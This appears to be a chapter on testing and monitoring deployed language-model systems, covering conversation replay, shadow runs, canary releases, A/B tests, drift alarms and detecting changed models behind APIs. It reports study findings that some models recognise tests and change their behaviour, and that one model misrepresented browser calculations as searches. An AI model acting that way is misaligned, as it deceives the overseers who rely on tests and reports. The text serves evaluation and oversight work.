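Work at OpenAI illustrates how much such differences can matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in live traffic after the new model's release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but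 presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release period. This removed the difference in what users were asking, but the largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a separate pipeline for generating the test replies, which they have since changed.

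A fault that affects few requests barely changes the average score. Suppose the shop runs its 1,000 test cases through the live service while 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers. About eight cases would reach those servers, and even if all eight changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points, about as much as it typically varies between two runs of an unchanged prompt. If 16% of requests went to faulty servers, about 160 cases would reach them. If a fifth of those cases changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which a test of this size could probably detect.

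Customers would notice the fault before it showed up in the average. At a constant rate of 0.8%, a customer who sends 45 independent requests has a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. With routing like Anthropic's, where follow-ups tend to return to the same server, fewer customers would be affected, but each would get more bad answers.

Repeated tuning against one test set can also hide a decline, because the highest-scoring prompt usually owes part of its score to chance. Suppose the shop tries ten equally good prompts on the same 200 cases, and any two of them get different verdicts on 10% of the cases. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points, so the independent chance error in each score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above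 the mean, so it would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about 2.4 points. That could hide a real loss of 2 points. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether this happened with the length limit. An overly narrow set of evaluations would explain the result equally well.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they behave with users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Shown one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. *EvalDetectBench* measures only recognition, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a study of openly available models, found that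 some do change their behaviour when they detect a test. They may try harder to pass, or comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake, so a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. Tests are often easy to recognise from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Developers have therefore begun to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that 5.1% of replayed conversations were classified as tests, practically the same rate as for real traffic. Anthropic also found that scenarios derived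 from real sessions were more realistic, although one of its two measures could still distinguish them from the originals.

### What a better test set can catch, and what needs live data

The right tests would have caught most of the faults in the three incidents, or at least made them easier to find. The table lists the best available test for each cause and what would remain unknown until release.

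| Why the tests missed the fault | What could catch it before release | What only live data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the behaviour | Cases and a grader for it, once somebody has named it | Behaviour that nobody anticipated and that no review of sample outputs turned up |
| The set lacked long or resumed sessions | Scripted sessions with many turns, idle periods and returns | Unusual combinations of features that users reach on their own |
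| The test version differed from the public one | Tests that run through the exact public version | Effects of real load and of real changes to accounts |
| The fault affected a small slice | More cases from that slice, if the team knows it exists | Faults on particular servers, or ones that begin after release |
| The team kept tuning against one set | Fresh held-back cases and a broader set | Whether users' own tasks went better |
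| The model recognised the test | Cases drawn from real conversations | How the model behaves in situations that past conversations don't contain |

Replaying real conversations addresses several of these problems because the team doesn't have to think of every case. It can also reveal behaviour that nobody had written a test for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the model's release. But this is one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

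The forecasts were most useful when a rate of misbehaviour was about to change. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset where the two methods could be compared, replay was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

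Replay can also miss problems. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, so a fault that builds up over later turns might not appear. They also had to leave out conversations with attached files, so they would have missed any fault specific to those. Replayed messages also come from people who were using the old model. If a shop's new assistant can change delivery addresses, nobody will have asked the old one to do so in the same way.

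A team can simulate the customers too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose developers ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations exposed failed tool calls and a misconfigured server before any customer encountered them. But the developers replaced every tool that changes records with a mock, so they could not test the real back-end systems, their delays or any lasting effects. In the shop's case, a simulation like this could show that the assistant requests a refund correctly, but not that the payment system then pays it twice.

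Anthropic's routing fault is the clearest case for measuring the live service. The jump to 16% followed a routine load-balancing change, with no new model or prompt to trigger a release gate like the shop's. Even a perfect test set would have passed if run before 5 August. Running the same set repeatedly on the production servers could have revealed the fault, if the tests were sensitive enough and reached the affected machines. Such tests still use fixed questions, but they measure the servers customers are using at the time.

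Live data can also show what users prefer, as with Claude Code's effort setting. Anthropic's tests had measured how much lower effort reduced intelligence and shortened waits, but not which mattered more to users. Users told Anthropic that they preferred higher intelligence by default and would choose lower effort for simple tasks. In the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI also consulted users before the launch, but through aggregate ratings and usage patterns, which can't distinguish a user who got good advice from one who enjoyed being agreed with.

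## Trying a change on real requests before full release

Suppose the shop's shorter system prompt has passed its release gate. Before releasing it to every customer, the shop can try it on real requests in four ways: replay logged conversations, do a shadow run that answers live requests without showing customers the answers, do a canary release to a small share of traffic, or run a randomised A/B test. Customers don't see the new answers in a replay or shadow run, so bad answers can't reach them, but the shop can't measure how customers would react.

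### Replaying logged conversations

The shop can replay its logged conversations much as OpenAI did, having the new version write the next reply to a customer's message. It should also rerun the same messages through the old version. If the old version's replayed answers differ from its live ones by more than the usual noise, something is wrong with the replay. For example, an account record may be missing. The shop can run this check before the release because the old version is already live.

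Recent logs are probably the best source of test requests. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of this.

Replay becomes less dependable after the first reply. Suppose the old version asked a customer for an order number, and the customer typed it. The new version finds the order itself and asks for a photo of the damage. The next message in the log is still the order number, which doesn't answer the new request.

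In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with simulated users who react to what a model says. They picked pairs of models in which one passed a scenario and the other failed it. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of its verdicts changed to a pass. When they gave the passing model the user messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% changed to a fail. Replaying user messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of verdicts. Replay would change fewer verdicts in an ordinary test set, because these pairs were chosen to disagree, but the results show that logged messages bias verdicts toward those of the old version.

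Sessions with tools have the same weakness. If the new version looks up a different order, the log contains no result for that lookup, and letting an untested version use the real tools could do harm. Williams and colleagues used another model as a simulator to invent the missing results in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The original session helps less when the new version takes very different steps.

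A simulated user can also continue the conversation. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried this at Meta and compared the resulting scores with A/B tests. They used F1 to measure agreement, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that were predicted. F1 rose from 68% with no simulated turns to 82% with three, then fell to 76% with eight. On a broader set of experiments, the gain from three turns was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from extra turns.

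### Why reweighting old logs fails for long answers

Logs also contain customers' reactions, which a replay can't produce for new answers. Off-policy evaluation tries to reuse those reactions. It gives each logged answer a weight, the importance ratio, that reflects how much likelier the new version is to produce it:

w = P_new(answer | request) / P_old(answer | request)

estimated quality of the new version = average of w × outcome over the logged answers.

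Reweighting logged outcomes works well when the system chooses between a few actions. Suppose the old version transfers 20% of refund disputes to a human agent and sends a help link to the rest, while the new version would transfer 40%. Each logged transfer gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each link gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If 90% of the transferred customers and 70% of those sent a link were satisfied, the estimated satisfaction rate is 78% for the new version, against 74% for the old one.

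An answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its ratio is the product of the ratios for every token, so small differences multiply. According to *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. As a result, a few answers dominate the average.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calculate it as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each answer. Suppose the log ratios of the tokens are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two versions typically differ by about 10% on each token. For n answers of T tokens, the effective sample size is then about n × e^(−0.01T). For the shop's 100,000 weekly answers, it would be about 90,000 if each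 answer had 10 tokens, 5,000 at 300 tokens, and only 5 at 1,000 tokens. If the versions differed by 20% per token, it would be less than one at 300 tokens.

The results for agents are just as discouraging. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the ratios for whole sessions spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one standard estimator returned values up to 6 × 10²⁰. Limiting the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but also biases it, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes.

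Steadier weights don't solve the coverage problem either. Landesberg and Narayan raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the log, yet the accuracy of version rankings based on the reweighted logs was still close to chance. The old version had seldom written the kind of answer the new one typically would, and reweighting can't add reactions to answers that nobody received. The method also needs accurate token probabilities. A copy of the logged model should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but the probabilities available through the API gave 26%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating and grading new answers instead, and keeping reweighting for short outputs, choices between tools and nearly identical versions.

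### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the shop sends a copy of each live request to the new version and records its answer, but shows the customer only the old version's answer. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running reliable services, calls this traffic teeing. The new version works with current questions, help pages and order records, so the run can reveal slow responses, high costs, malformed outputs and failed searches.

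The shop can also compare the verifier's scores for the two versions. If the share of drafts scoring at least 0.7 rose from 78% to 85%, reviewers would get 7,000 fewer drafts a week. Without labels, though, the shop couldn't tell whether the answers had improved or the mistakes had become harder for the verifier to catch.

A shadow run shares replay's weakness in long conversations, because the customer's next message responds to the old version's answer. It also has to leave out any tool that changes records, or a customer might get two refunds. Even reading data can distort the results. In Google's example, two versions share a cache, a store of recently used data, and the duplicate requests make the cache look more effective than it would be with one version.

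### Canary releases and faults that affect few requests

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users or requests for a limited time and compares the results with those for the rest, called the control. This limits the harm a bad version can do. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank launched each version of a card-delivery assistant at 1% of traffic and then increased the share.

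Google recommends releasing a change in stages. The first stage should be small and rely on clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while later stages can use measures that need more data. The canary (the new version) and the control (the current version) should run at the same time, because a before-and-after comparison might only reflect differences in customer behavior, such as between weekdays and weekends. The operator also has to separate the results by version. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of requests but gets 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of only 1%, which might look like ordinary variation.

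Even after that separation, a fault that affects few of the canary's requests is hard to see. Suppose 5% of the shop's drafts contain a serious error, such as a wrong amount. (The 20% error rate used earlier includes lesser mistakes.) The shorter prompt has lost a line about orders partly paid with a gift card. Such orders come up in 0.8% of requests, and the missing line spoils half of those answers, so the rate of serious errors rises from 5% to 5.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the shop needs

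n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.054 × 0.946) / 0.004² ≈ 48,000 labelled answers per version.

A canary with 5% of traffic gets 5,000 requests a week, so it would need almost ten weeks to collect enough answers. Even if people labelled many more answers from the control, the canary would still need about 25,000. Giving the new version half of all traffic would shorten the test to a week, but it would expose ten times as many customers to that version, and people would have to label 96,000 answers, which would take 3,200 hours at two minutes each.

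Labelling a targeted slice is far cheaper:

| Answers the shop labels | Serious errors, old and new version | Labels per version | Requests the canary must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5% and 5.4% | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Questions about refund amounts (10% of traffic, including every gift-card case) | 5% and 9% | 630 | 6,300 |
| Orders partly paid with a gift card (0.8% of traffic) | 5% and 55% | About 20 | 2,500 |

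The formula gives only 9 labels for the last row, but it is unreliable for such small samples, so 20 leaves a margin.

Even if the shop has no reason to suspect gift cards in particular, it could label 20 answers from each of 50 slices, defined by topic, language, payment method or server, for a total of 1,000 labels per version. As in an offline test, some slices will look bad by chance, so the shop should recheck each of those on fresh answers. A fault spread thinly across all 50 slices could still go undetected.

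### Running an A/B test

An A/B test usually has larger groups and runs longer than a canary, because it has to show whether the new version is better as well as whether it is safe. The operator can randomise by request or by user. Randomising by request gives more independent observations, but one customer may then get both versions. Google warns that an answer from the canary can change the customer's next request, which may go to the control. That would happen constantly in a conversation, so the shop should assign each customer to one version for the whole test.

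The analysis must then account for the tendency of requests from the same customer to have similar results. If each customer sends five requests and the correlation between results from the same customer is 0.2, the test needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many requests. The 48,000 requests per version in the gift-card example would become about 86,000.

The outcome measured matters as much as the size of the groups. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Meta's chatbot on at least a million prompts each. The version trained hardest to earn "Love" reactions got 28% more of them than the baseline but had scored lower on helpfulness offline. They also found that too much of this training could make a model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o likewise favoured a version that pleased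 users. The shop could guard against this by having experts label a random sample of answers from both groups.

Detecting changes in rare reactions also requires very large tests. Users gave Love reactions to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. At that rate, detecting a 10% relative increase takes about 1.6 million messages per version, or 33 weeks of the shop's entire traffic.

### When to stop and when to roll back

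A team that checks an A/B test repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks good will often ship a change that does nothing. If the two versions are equally good and the team checks five times at the 5% level, it will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. A sequential test corrects for repeated checks by using a stricter threshold. Pocock's method, from clinical trials, keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five checks. However, a test that runs to the end may need about a quarter more data. Anytime-valid tests allow a check after every request but have wider confidence intervals. Even with a valid method, stopping early tends to exaggerate the gain, because tests are most likely to stop early when random variation has made the new version look better than it is.

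The shop should write its rollback rules before the test starts, and make it easier to stop for harm than for success. For example, one confirmed privacy breach could trigger an immediate rollback, and a sharp rise in failed requests could pause the release automatically. The shop could also roll back once a sequential test shows that the new version's answer quality is more than 3 points worse. Google also recommends absolute limits, because a bad canary can overload systems it shares with the control and make both look equally poor.

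A rollback requires the old model, prompt, documents and threshold to be ready for use. It won't undo refunds the new version has already promised.

Some effects take weeks to appear. The finance department may refuse a promised refund a month later, or customers may enjoy a chattier assistant at first and then tire of it. Li and colleagues compared results after three and seven days and found that no effect that was significant at both points changed direction. That is reassuring about short tests, but a week is too short to reveal either of the shop's problems. Han and colleagues caution that long-term outcomes, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict than reactions. As long as the provider still offers the old model, the shop could keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for two months after the release and compare refund disputes and repeat contacts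 between the two groups.

### How well offline scores predict A/B results

A/B tests are slow, so teams would like to ship some changes on offline scores alone. Several recent studies have compared offline scores with online results. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues found that versions with fewer offline failures got higher customer satisfaction scores. The two best versions cut the offline failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37 points. Another version barely improved either offline or online. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. The changes were also large, since the first version could only search help pages or transfer the customer, and later ones could track and reissue cards. The result therefore gives little guidance on choosing between two similar prompts.

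Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between offline scores and the change in Love reactions across ten model versions. They had trained the scoring model on past Love reactions, so it was predicting the same kind of signal it had learned from. The correlation is weak evidence of whether the answers were correct.

Li and colleagues collected 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests, and computed every offline prediction before its test ran. Their main evidence is 113 comparisons from eight tests that ran after they had fixed their method. Their first predictor, a classifier that estimates whether a user will return within six hours, predicted 72 effects, of which 24 matched a significant online result and 31 were in the wrong direction. They then combined its score with three other facts known before the test, including whether the new model came from a higher or lower capability tier.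 This formula predicted 75 effects, of which 58 were right and none were in the wrong direction.

Most of that improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers. When both models were in the same tier, the formula was right on 25 of 42 predictions and the classifier alone on 23 of 40. An operator that edits a prompt without changing the model is usually making a same-tier comparison.

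*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) recommends checking whether changes in a team's offline score have predicted changes in the online outcome across similar past releases. A judge that agrees with experts on individual answers can still fail this test. If it is slightly harsher on the new version's style, it can even make a real gain look like a loss. In one of the paper's examples, a judge recognises 90% of good answers from the old version but 87% from the new one, and a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25.

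Noise can also hide a useful relationship. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support assistant, offline effects explain 60% of the variation in online effects, but realistic measurement error in both would reduce that figure to 24% in the raw data. After correcting for the noise, the team could ship a change if its offline score rose by at least 2.94 points and drop it if the score fell by at least 3.02, with at most a 10% risk of error either way. Only 20% of changes would meet either threshold, and the rest would still need an A/B test. The example also assumes records of 200 past releases, far more than a shop is likely to have.

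Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A judge's ratings of how clearly a headline described its article explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. To ship a headline without a test, the rule would have required an impossible gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale. Measuring clarity more precisely would not have helped, but the result doesn't show that judges are useless, because clarity and clicks are different goals.

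A team that ships changes on offline scores alone no longer collects online results, so it can't tell when the scores stop predicting those results. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random share of the changes that qualify to ship without an online test.

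## Watching live traffic for shifts

After the shop rolls out the new prompt, it has no control group unless it keeps some customers on the old version. Without one, it has to compare today's traffic with traffic from an earlier period. A monitor automates that comparison and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough. To build one, the shop must decide which earlier period to compare against, what to track, how to measure the difference, how large a difference triggers an alarm, and who responds to it.

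### Choosing a reference and a distance

The reference should be a period whose quality the shop has checked with labelled answers, because matching a bad month doesn't show that the system is working well. A fixed reference period reveals gradual decline, but it also triggers alarms every holiday season. A rolling reference, such as the previous week, adapts to the seasons but can hide gradual decline. If the share of drafts that the verifier accepts drops by 0.3 percentage points a week, each weekly comparison looks normal, but after ten weeks the share is 3 points lower. The shop can use both references and compare each day with the same day of the week in the reference period.

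For a simple rate, such as refusals, the difference in percentage points is enough. For a quantity such as answer length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two periods' cumulative distributions. For categories such as topics, one option is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in each category's share. Another is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

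distance = √[(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)) / ln 2],

where p and q are a category's shares in the two periods and m is their average.

Suppose the shop's questions shift from 60% orders, 15% refunds and 25% accounts to 50%, 30% and 20%. The total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance are both about 0.15. If a new topic instead takes 5% of traffic evenly from the others, the total variation distance is only 0.05, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.16. The Jensen–Shannon distance therefore suits an operator that wants early notice of new topics.

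A significance test alone is a poor alarm on a busy system. With 100,000 questions a week, a rise in refund questions from 15.0% to 15.5% is about three standard errors, so it would be statistically significant although it hardly matters. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity at production scale among the open problems in monitoring. The shop should also require a minimum size of change before raising an alarm.

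### What to track

Topic, language and message length are easy to chart, but a topic chart depends on categories that someone chose in advance. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can help find questions that fit no category. The shop could measure the distance from each new question's embedding to the nearest one from the reference period, and set a cut-off that only 1% of ordinary questions exceed. If 3% of this week's questions exceed it, someone should read those questions.

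Every signal has both harmless and harmful explanations, so the shop should decide in advance what to check first.

| Signal | A harmless reason for a change | A harmful reason | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and languages | Parcel returns after a holiday | Growth in a topic the assistant handles badly | Error rate on that topic |
| Distance between embeddings | New wording for an old question | A product that the help pages don't cover | The most distant questions |
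| Answer length | More thorough answers | Padding, or answers that stop too soon | Answers to a fixed set of questions |
| Refusals | More requests that deserve refusal | Refusals of valid questions | A sample of refused questions |
| Format failures | A stricter format checker | Output that the next program can't read | Recent changes to prompt, model and software |
| Share the verifier accepts | Easier questions | Mistakes that the verifier no longer catches | Fresh labels from both sides of the threshold |

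As in a shadow run, a rising accepted share after a model upgrade can't be interpreted without labels.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The effect of a shift in topics depends on how well the assistant handles each one. Suppose generator A gets 37% of refund questions wrong and 17% of the rest. With refunds at 15% of traffic, its overall error rate is 20%. If refunds double to 30%, the error rate rises to 23%, which means 3,000 more wrong answers a week. If the assistant handled refunds as well as everything else, the same shift would not change the error rate.

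Quality can also fall while every chart stays flat. Suppose the refund policy in the earlier example changes but the help page doesn't, so 2,000 correct answers a week become wrong. Customers ask the same questions, and the assistant gives the same answers at the same length. The verifier checks against the same outdated page and still accepts 95% of the newly wrong answers. Escaped errors rise from 2,000 to 3,900 a week, while the accepted share stays at 78%. Only fresh labels from someone who knows the new policy, or later complaints, would reveal the fault.

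### False alarms and detection delay

An A/B test ends after a few weeks, but a monitor runs indefinitely, so even a small chance of error at each check eventually produces a false alarm. If the shop checks 20 signals every day at the usual 5% level, it will get about one false alarm a day, and people will soon stop reading the alarms. A stricter limit produces fewer false alarms but detects real faults later.

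Suppose the accepted share averages 78% and ordinarily varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. Chance alone would account for only 0.35 points with about 14,000 drafts a day. Most of the variation therefore comes from real differences between days, and the shop should estimate it from past records instead of a sampling formula. If the daily variation is independent and follows a normal distribution, the trade-off looks like this:

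| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a 1-point fall | Average days to detect a 2-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day at least 2 points below average | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| One day at least 3 points below average | 740 | 44 | 6 |
| One day at least 4 points below average | 32,000 | 740 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum above 5 points | 930 | 10 | 4 |

The cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up shortfalls too small to trigger a daily limit. The running total grows by each day's shortfall below 77.5% and shrinks when the share is higher, but never goes below zero. The rule detects a lasting 1-point fall in about 10 days, compared with 44 for the 3-point limit, and gives slightly fewer false alarms. A daily or hourly limit detects a sudden collapse faster, so many operators would want both.

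One fault can also set off several alarms. Truncated answers, for instance, may trigger alarms for length, formatting and verifier rejections. Grouping alarms that start together saves reviewers from investigating the same fault more than once.

### Detecting a changed model behind an API

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called most primes composite. A model that always answered "composite" would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the fall may partly reflect a new default answer rather than a lost ability. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, which a chart of answer length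 would have shown immediately. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the result shows the effect of an upgrade and is not evidence that a provider secretly changed a fixed version.

To find unannounced changes, an operator can send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the replies. Keeping the prompts the same rules out input drift. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to text that developers collect from an API at different times. The method can also detect some subtle prompt-injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the model's input.

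Newer methods need far less text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives its most likely next tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because the provider processes requests in varying batches and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages over two adjacent windows of 24 requests. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use more text.

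Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They raised an alarm only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Such a strict limit makes sense because, with 4,536 checks a day, a limit of 3 standard deviations would produce about six false alarms a day even if the fluctuations were normally distributed.

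They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Of those they contacted, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software either. At the time, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

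*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does without log probabilities by using prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two first tokens. Even at temperature 0, small fluctuations in the servers make the reply to such a prompt alternate between the two tokens, and a slight change to the model can make it consistently favor one of them. To find these prompts, the operator sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. The operator then samples up to five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

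In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, this method found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The four-day minimum filters out brief disturbances but delays confirmation. The method is also hard to use with models that don't accept a temperature setting or that hide their first reasoning tokens.

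Both methods could easily miss a fault on a few servers. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a customer sending one probe an hour would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server on a given day. One odd reply among 24 would barely have moved the average. The operator can't tell from an alarm whether answers have improved or worsened, so the next step is to rerun its labelled test set against the live service.

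### Combining a few human labels with many model-made ones

An alarm about harm has to use some measure of correctness. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small stream of true labels with a larger stream of labels from a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on expert-labelled answers).

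Suppose the shop's judge finds errors in 16% of a large unlabelled sample. On a smaller sample, experts find errors in 22% of answers and the judge finds them in 17%. The judge's rate is 5 points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the large one is 16 + 5 = 21%. Both samples must be drawn at random from the same traffic. If the experts labelled only drafts from the review queue, the correction would be wrong for the answers that customers receive automatically.

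The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and calculates a lower confidence bound for the average error rate. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance, such as 3 percentage points. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, however bad the judge is. A bad judge makes the estimate noisier and delays the alarm. The method can limit that delay by using past data to reduce the weight of the judge's labels.

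Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model answering questions from public benchmarks. At each step the monitor received one question with its true label and 15 without, and from step 200 the questions became harder. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using true labels alone, so detection took about 220 steps instead of 250, or 12% less time. The best result, with an average alarm at step 450, came from using GPT-4.1 to supply the extra labels and adjusting their weight. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% total chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for detection.

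In their image-classification test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. The combined method raised one at about step 760, and the method that used only true labels raised one at about step 800.

Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slower to detect a decline the longer a system has worked well. Suppose the shop's error rate jumps from 20% to 30% after 10 good weeks. Even if the error rates were measured exactly, the average would take more than four weeks to pass 23%. After 50 good weeks, it would take more than 21 weeks. The method is designed to detect persistent decline, so the shop would need a separate alarm for sudden faults. It could also restart the average at each release, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

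### Monitoring conversations that nobody may read

Privacy rules can prevent an operator from reading the conversations it needs to monitor. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on asked how to review system logs without invading users' privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's ProxyDrift, which replaces each conversation with a structured summary. A language model working inside a protected environment fills in 17 fields, such as the user's intent, tone and subject. Software measures four more, including the language and the length of the request. Only the summary leaves that environment, and the system adds up the results each day.

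For each field, ProxyDrift measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between live traffic and the offline test set. It then compares that distance with the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories:

alignment = 1 − actual distance / average distance after shuffling.

A score of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means the test set resembles live traffic no better than chance. The overall score gives more weight to fields that experts consider important and less to fields that largely repeat information from other fields.

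Levit and colleagues used a week of requests for Excel files from April 2026 as the reference. Microsoft's old hand-built test set scored only 0.284 against it. Sets of about 1,000 synthetic summaries scored 0.897 when the system drew each field separately and 0.917 when it also preserved relationships between fields. The synthetic sets were almost certain to score well because the system drew them from the same week's statistics. The old set's low score is more informative because it shows how far a test set can differ from actual use without anyone noticing.

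The mismatch also affected the quality scores. When the team turned the synthetic summaries into full requests, a judge gave the assistant an average accuracy score of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.29 on the old set. Its reliability score was 3.44, compared with 3.85. The old set had probably made the assistant look better than it was, although this comparison doesn't include experts' grades of real conversations.

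The summaries can reveal only changes that their categories capture. If a new kind of request fits no category, the model has to mark it as unknown or put it in the wrong one. To find unclear categories, Levit and colleagues turned summaries into requests, had the model summarise those requests, and compared the new summaries with the originals. Merging and redefining categories cut the average mismatch from 0.28 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator that changes the summarising model would also need to run the old and new versions on the same sample, because otherwise a change in labelling could look like a change in users.

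### What operators monitor, and how well it works

In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that the most commonly monitored properties were operational performance (such as speed, errors and cost), input shifts, safety, and output shifts. For generative systems, sources often described using a language model to judge the answers. Software usually handled detection and alerts, while people still did much of the work of choosing metrics and investigating problems.

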